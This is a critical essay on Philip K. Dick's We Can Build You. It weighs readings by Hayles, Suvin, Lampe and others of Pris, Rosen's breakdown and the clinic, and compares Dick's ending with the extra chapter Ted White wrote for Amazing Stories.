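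Dick called his attraction to such women a "tropism", a term he took from accounts of simple machines with a built-in pull towards light. As Hayles points out, that makes Dick the one who behaves like a machine. In the novel, Pris later takes the name Pris Womankind, a rough translation of her German surname. Rosen says she is both life itself and "anti-life, the dead, the cruel" to him. No actual eighteen-year-old could be all that, so Rosen is describing a role, and Hayles gives good reason to think Dick had that role in mind before he created the character.

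Even so, the pattern doesn't explain everything Pris says. Her list of what a woman can be is a specific complaint about American life around 1962, and it reflects badly on the men who find her unnatural.

McInnis (2018), in *The Posthuman Vision of Philip K. Dick*, objects that Hayles merges two ideas and that Dick never says a schizoid is an android. But Dick does say this in a sentence Hayles quotes, where he calls anyone who doesn't care about humans "schizoid and like Pris" and, in his view, an android. McInnis has better evidence in a 1981 interview, in which Dick explained the android as a metaphor for people who are physically human but behave in a non-human way. Taken as a metaphor, the remark about Pris is harsh but tolerable. It's difficult to read the 1976 essay as gently, because Dick stressed the word "thing" there.

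### Illness and coldness

A plainer complaint is that the book treats a mentally ill teenager as less than human because she is ill. Rosen certainly does. When he realizes that he loves her, he lists her "eyes of ice" and her schizoid type and ends with "what a thing to fall in love with". This is an ugly way to think when the testing law is in force.

In the book's defense, illness does not always count against a character. Lincoln's breakdown makes him seem more human to Rosen, who also breaks down. In a letter to the critic Patricia Warrick, which Hayles cites, Dick drew a "sharp line" between the schizoid, who is cold and wants power over others, and the schizophrenic, who suffers and is mostly a danger to himself. But the novel blurs that line with Pris. She is diagnosed with schizophrenia and Rosen calls her schizoid, so her illness is hard to tell apart from her bad character.

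Barrows is at least as cold as Pris, but nobody has committed him. The detachment that helps to make her a patient has also helped him become a magnate with his picture on a magazine. Rosen's psychiatrist, Dr. Horstowski, tells him that they live in a society "where detachment is almost essential", which would make Barrows well adjusted. The plot casts more doubt on who is sick than Rosen does, or than Dick did when he later wrote about Pris. But in the novel Dick never gives her the sympathy he gives Lincoln for his misery.

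### The names come back

Dick reused some of this material in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), in which a bounty hunter, Rick Deckard, kills androids that have escaped to Earth. Rosen, the surname of the narrator in *We Can Build You*, is the name of the company that makes the androids and of one of its products, Rachael Rosen. Pris, the woman the narrator couldn't have, shares her first name with Pris Stratton, an android of the same model as Rachael and physically identical to her.

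The mood organ also returns in Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* In *We Can Build You*, Rosen admits that a player might in theory hit on the combination for nirvana, but he dismisses the instrument as escape. In the first sentence of the later novel, a mood organ beside the bed wakes Rick Deckard with a "merry little surge of electricity". His wife, Iran, notices that it has let her sense the emptiness of their building without feeling anything about it. She says people used to call that a mental illness, "absence of appropriate affect", so she searches the dial until she finds a setting for despair. A household device now produces the flatness that helped to put Pris Frauenzimmer in a clinic, and Iran has to use the same device to get rid of it.

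The third and largest change is that empathy is now the official boundary between human and android. Bounty hunters test for it with questions that, Okapal notes, nearly all involve killing an animal. Pris Frauenzimmer, who couldn't stand a dog or a cat, might well fail. Pris Stratton cuts the legs off a spider to see how many it needs to walk. Dick has restored the usual contrast between cold machines and warm people, but only as something the authorities believe, and the characters soon find flaws in it. When Deckard tells the android singer Luba Luft that an android doesn't care what happens to another android, she answers that he must be an android himself, since his job is to kill them.

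Gregg Rickman, who wrote a biography of Dick, considers *We Can Build You* close enough to *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* to serve as its prequel. According to Barnes & Noble's *The Secret History of the Book That Inspired Blade Runner*, he bases this on the narrator's job at a company that builds androids from scratch and on a character named Pris. In *‘What Is This Sickness?’*, Rickman (1995) also links the two books by reading both in terms of dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which a person has more than one identity.

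The plots of *We Can Build You* and *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* give little reason to link the two novels. The Stanton and the Lincoln are electronic copies of particular dead men, while the later androids are biological and come in standard models, and the first Pris is a human being. The link is much stronger as an account of how Dick's ideas developed, provided the reader knows that he wrote *We Can Build You* first. *Philip K Dick's We Can Build You* notes that the 1972 publication date led Warrick to treat the novel as an inferior return to an idea left over from *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, when Dick had written it years before.

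## Rosen's breakdown and the two endings

Dick drops the Stanton and the Lincoln from *We Can Build You* with a good part of the book still to go, whereas the androids in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* stay in the story until Deckard has killed the ones he is hunting. After Pris leaves, Rosen becomes obsessed with her and wants to murder Barrows. He turns violent, and the rest of the novel follows him through the mental health system.

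The turn is less sudden than it sounds, because Rosen has worried about being a machine from the start. *Products of dystopia* quotes the early scene in which Maury is about to show him the Stanton, and Rosen asks, more or less as a joke, whether it is a "Louis Rosen dummy" that will take his place. By the time he sees his psychiatrist, Dr. Horstowski, he is claiming to be one of Pris's simulacra. Horstowski tells him his real problem is hostility towards Maury and Pris. Before he leaves, Rosen insists he wasn't kidding: "There used to be a Louis Rosen, but no more." He thinks something has been wrong with him since Maury telephoned Barrows, which was before the firm switched on the Lincoln and before he fell in love with Pris.

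### The clinic

Ragland Nisea, the psychologist who assesses Rosen after his outburst, gives him a test and reads him a diagnosis based on the result. Rosen accepts it without much thought. The government then commits him, and at the Kasanin Clinic Dr. Albert Shedd treats him with "controlled fugues", hallucinations that Shedd induces with drugs at regular intervals so that Rosen can live through his obsession and get over it. Over more than two hundred fugues, Rosen lives out a marriage with Pris and loses track of time.

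Visagie's dissertation calls the fugues "an interminable hell", though the treatment gives Rosen the wife he wanted. Despite the change of scene, the fugues resemble the making of the simulacra, because Rosen uses Shedd's drugs to build a Pris from memory, much as she built the Lincoln from records. His copy marries him, which the real Pris never wanted to do.

Shedd eventually suspects Rosen of faking his illness, and the clinic releases him. Pris, a patient there again, tells Rosen she is much too sick to leave and may have to stay forever. He last sees her carding and weaving the wool of black sheep, "without a thought for me or for any other thing".

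The critic Evan Lampe, in *Philip K. Dick and the World We Live In* (2015), sees waste in this last scene, since Rosen will go back to his career while the clinic teaches a brilliant designer to knit. Visagie agrees and calls the work banal. But Pris has always been happiest working with her hands, and Rosen describes her as "utterly involved" when she works with the wool. She may be wasted there and still be more at peace than she was with Barrows. Rosen can't tell, and Dick ends the book without settling the question.

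### The chapter in the magazine

The January 1970 issue of *Amazing Stories* included an additional chapter that Ted White wrote for *A. Lincoln, Simulacrum*. It opens at a bus stop outside the clinic, where Rosen is trying to sort his real memories from the ones the drugs gave him. The Lincoln arrives in an air-conditioned car, having volunteered to fetch him because it feels partly responsible for his troubles. It remarks that they have certain things in common, and tells him that his father has died and that Maury is keeping his job open.

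Rosen looks at the machine and wonders how he ever believed that the firm had revived the real Lincoln. He asks if it knows that it is "only a point of view". It answers, "Are not we all?" Rosen says that Pris made it to match her own idea of Lincoln, and that she didn't know the real one. The Lincoln says it is aware of the facts, but "they make my awareness of myself no less real". Rosen is shocked by how right this is. He says his fugues were just as real to him, and they changed him as any experience would.

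Then Rosen begins to suspect that this is a substitute, not the simulacrum he saw Pris, Maury and Bundy make. He decides to pinch its arm to see if the skin turns white and then red. The Lincoln tells him that people outside the car are watching, but nobody is there. Rosen pinches, and two red spots appear. The Lincoln smiles sardonically and pinches him back, hard enough to make him yowl, but Rosen's skin doesn't change color.

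The scene cuts to Sam Barrows, who explains that Maury had approached him with the idea of historical simulacra some time before Rosen heard of it. Barrows saw bigger possibilities and had Maury build Rosen, his father and his brother and put them into the piano business as a trial. Pris thought Rosen up, and he was her "pride and joy". Later models, such as the Lincoln, have capillaries and can blush. The pinch test therefore exposes Rosen only because he is an early model, and the Lincoln would have passed it.

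Barrows sends Rosen to the Moon, where he lives in the Sea of Serenity with a wife designed to his specifications, who looks nothing like Pris. Of the six families on the block, he says, one is human "and the other four think they are". He runs the lunar branch of the piano company and places the old advertisement for a repossessed spinet, which still attracts plenty of customers. He tries not to think about whether they are programmed to like spinets. Sometimes he wonders what Barrows did with the Lincoln.

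### Is it Lincoln, and is it anybody?

Rosen's argument in the car bears on whether the machine is Abraham Lincoln. The makers could record only what had survived, so where Lincoln had kept something to himself or a written record had been lost, Pris had to fill the gap with what she believed. Rosen also sees that nobody noticed because the makers had used the same sources he did. The machine knew whatever he looked up about Lincoln, and checking it against those sources could not reveal errors they already contained.

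This is a good reason to doubt that the copy is accurate, but a weaker reason to deny that it is Lincoln, since a man can forget most of his private life and still be himself. Perfect records wouldn't prove that the machine is Lincoln either. A firm with the tapes could make a second Lincoln, and the two machines couldn't both be the man who died in 1865. Rosen comes closer to the real difficulty, which is that only information about Lincoln continued from the man to the machine. When the Lincoln says that it seems to have fallen asleep and woken in a century with some of the answers, Rosen tells it that it did not fall asleep when Booth's bullet struck.

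The Lincoln more or less grants this but claims that it is somebody. Its first reply, that everyone has a view of the universe, is true but dodges Rosen's point that it is a product of Pris's view of Lincoln. Its second reply is much better. If it is aware of itself, being wrong about its own past doesn't change that. Rosen's fugues are a fair comparison, since he experienced a marriage that never happened.

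But the reply holds only if the Lincoln has experiences. Rosen knows that he had experiences in the clinic, because he had them, but he has only the Lincoln's word that it has any. A designer who wanted a convincing Lincoln would have built it to say something like that.

White's twist removes the question of how accurate a copy Rosen is. Rosen told Horstowski that he had replaced an earlier Louis Rosen, but in White's chapter no earlier one existed. The remaining question is whether he is a person. Readers who have followed his fears and his love affair for a whole novel will find it hard to say no, partly because a first-person narrator seems to have an inner life before he has done anything to prove it. Still, anyone who dismissed the Lincoln's talk as recitation now has to explain why Rosen's deserves more trust.

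### Whose idea was it?

White and Dick gave different accounts of where the chapter came from. In his letter about *A. Lincoln, Simulacrum*, White said that he telephoned Dick about the missing ending and Dick suggested that White write one. White proposed instead to draft something for Dick to rewrite. He sent what he called a "somewhat off-the-wall final chapter in skeletal form" and expected Dick to reject it or flesh it out. Dick changed three words, praised its economy and sent it back.

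In an interview quoted in the bibliography's entry on *We Can Build You*, Dick sarcastically told his two interviewers that White had added a chapter because everyone knows writers can't write their own books. He said he was very indebted to White, but he told Wollheim to take the chapter out. White then complains to him about what DAW did to "our book", and Dick replies, "They took the 'our' out of 'our book'!"

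The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. White never denies that Dick had the chapter removed, and Dick never says that he objected to it in 1969. They differ over whether White imposed it, and there White is more believable. His account is specific, and he claims only that Dick let the chapter through. By White's account, Dick had already given him the first fifty pages of another novel, *Deus Irae*, and asked him to finish it, so an invitation to write one chapter would not have been out of character. But White wrote his letter after Dick's death, when nobody could contradict him, and Dick may have changed just three words because he didn't care much about the magazine version. Most likely, Dick agreed to the ending for the magazine and didn't want it in the book.

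Even the length of White's ending is uncertain. The bibliography cites a catalogue that credits White with a "3,000 word ending", while the text online runs to about 2,000 words. A generous estimate in the catalogue would explain the difference.

### Did Dick abandon his subject?

Reviewers made the same complaint about the book that White had made about the manuscript. The science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon, reviewing it for *Galaxy* in January 1973, thought that Dick might well write a major novel but that "this isn't it". He thought the central theme was the manufacture of exact simulacra and what it would do to humanity, and that Dick had dropped it for a side issue, the love affair with Pris. Sturgeon admitted that the affair had him laughing and crying, but he compared himself and Dick to dieters gobbling hot fudge sundaes instead of getting on with their business.

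Suvin (1975), in *P.K. Dick's Opus*, makes a more political version of the charge. He argues that Dick left the Lincoln "to fizzle out" in favor of Pris, whom Suvin considers a Jungian figure. He regrets this because Dick had set the honesty of an earlier America against the corruption of the present one, then did little with the confrontation. Suvin attributes the failure to Dick's decline and places the book in a last period, from 1966 on, when Dick had turned from public life to "solitary anxieties".

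That explanation has the dates wrong, since Dick wrote the novel before *Martian Time-Slip*, which Suvin counts among Dick's masterpieces. Suvin (2022), a later version of the essay, still uses the magazine date. *Philip K Dick's We Can Build You* points to clues in the text, namely the struggling small business and themes of company life that belong to the 1950s. Suvin's criticism of the plot still stands, but it now applies to an experiment by a writer at his peak.

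Lampe's answer, as Visagie reports it, is that the clinic is the book's real subject. Nisea has the full power of a state that governs through therapy, and he works from a script. His account of Rosen's illness is little more than a textbook passage chosen by a test score. Shedd doubts the diagnosis but can't treat patients as he would like. Lampe thinks the system followed its own rules throughout and was "wrong at every stage". He connects this to the anti-psychiatry movement that emerged in the 1960s and to Dick's belief that society was the real patient.

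This reading explains much that Sturgeon's treats as a detour. The testing law, Pris's years in custody and Horstowski's consulting room all come long before the breakdown, so Dick's second subject is there from the beginning. It also explains why the last scene is bitter, since the system releases Rosen, who was hallucinating, and keeps Pris. But "wrong at every stage" goes too far. Rosen was seeing a woman who wasn't there and wanted to kill a man, so a doctor who found him ill was not just reading from a script. Dick's own life also complicates the reading. Visagie mentions that Dick would have found such a system disturbing, but also that he had used it to have his third wife committed against her will, on one doctor's signature.

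Okapal suggests a different connection. Barrows can see the Lincoln only as a thing and Pris only as a human being, while Rosen keeps having experiences that suggest the reverse. His breakdown could then come from finding that the word "human" no longer separates the people around him from the machines, which would connect the two halves of what Okapal calls the "broken-back" novel. This explains the scene with Horstowski better than Lampe does, since a man who no longer knows what divides people from simulacra might well wonder which he is. But Okapal only sketches the idea, and it doesn't explain Rosen's time in the clinic, where his fugues are about a marriage. He goes mad because Pris left him, and presumably would have even if she had never worked on simulacra.

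Csicsery-Ronay, in *Gregg Rickman and Others on Philip K. Dick*, reviews two more readings that try to unify the book. Rebecca Umland reads it as a story of courtly love, which suits Rosen's devotion to an unattainable woman but gives the simulacra only a small role. Rickman reads both Rosen and Pris as expressions of a trauma in Dick's childhood, and even hears "incest" in the word "insects". Treating every part as a symptom would unify almost any novel. Csicsery-Ronay finds Rickman's reading reductive and the evidence for the trauma thin.

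*The Grammar of We Can Build You* (2020), an essay on the blog Total Dickhead, finds the novel's unity in a grammatical mistake. On the second page Rosen writes of "an exchange between I and my partner", and he makes the same error at least twice more. The essay takes this as a sign that Rosen confuses himself as subject with himself as object, and quotes the psychologist Rollo May on that dilemma. May's book came out in 1967, five years too late to have influenced the novel. A salesman trying to sound correct would also make this mistake without confusing the two.

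Lampe's reading covers the most text. It explains most of what comes after the story turns and a good deal of what comes before, while Okapal's explains the turn itself. But Lampe's reading doesn't fully answer Sturgeon. Even if the novel has a second subject from the first chapter, readers can still expect some resolution of the first, and Dick never says what becomes of Barrows's settlement or of the Lincoln.

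### What White's chapter gains and loses

White does say what becomes of the settlement. In his chapter, the simulacra return, Barrows's plan is carried out, and Rosen's outburst to Horstowski proves literally true. The chapter also improves the earlier scene in which Rosen's father stands up for the Stanton. The father turns out to be a simulacrum himself, so both characters who quote Pascal are machines, and one was defending the other without knowing it.

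Dick himself used a similar twist in his story "Impostor", the subject of an essay that Csicsery-Ronay discusses. In the story, a man accused of being a robot protests that he is human and learns at the end that he isn't.

But it doesn't fit this novel well. Although Total Dickhead calls Dick's own ending one of his worst, it also calls White's "gimmicky and half-hearted" and questions whether anyone can drug a robot into a fugue. Shedd did this to Rosen more than two hundred times, apparently without noticing anything unusual. The doctor who saw Rosen's cut lip would have been looking at an early model without capillaries. It is also hard to see why Barrows would dismiss the Lincoln as a mechanical gimmick if he already owned three simulacra that passed for a family, unless he was pretending for the benefit of one of them.

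The larger loss in White's ending is Rosen's breakdown. In Dick's version, a human being comes to feel like a manufactured thing, and nobody around him can convincingly tell him why he isn't one. White makes the delusion true. The clinic's misjudgment then hardly matters, since its patient was a machine, and Rosen's hopeless love becomes something Pris put into him. When he learns this, he thinks what an "incredibly sick mind the child had", and gives her little other thought. He ends the chapter wondering about the Lincoln and doesn't ask about Pris, who was still in the clinic when he left.
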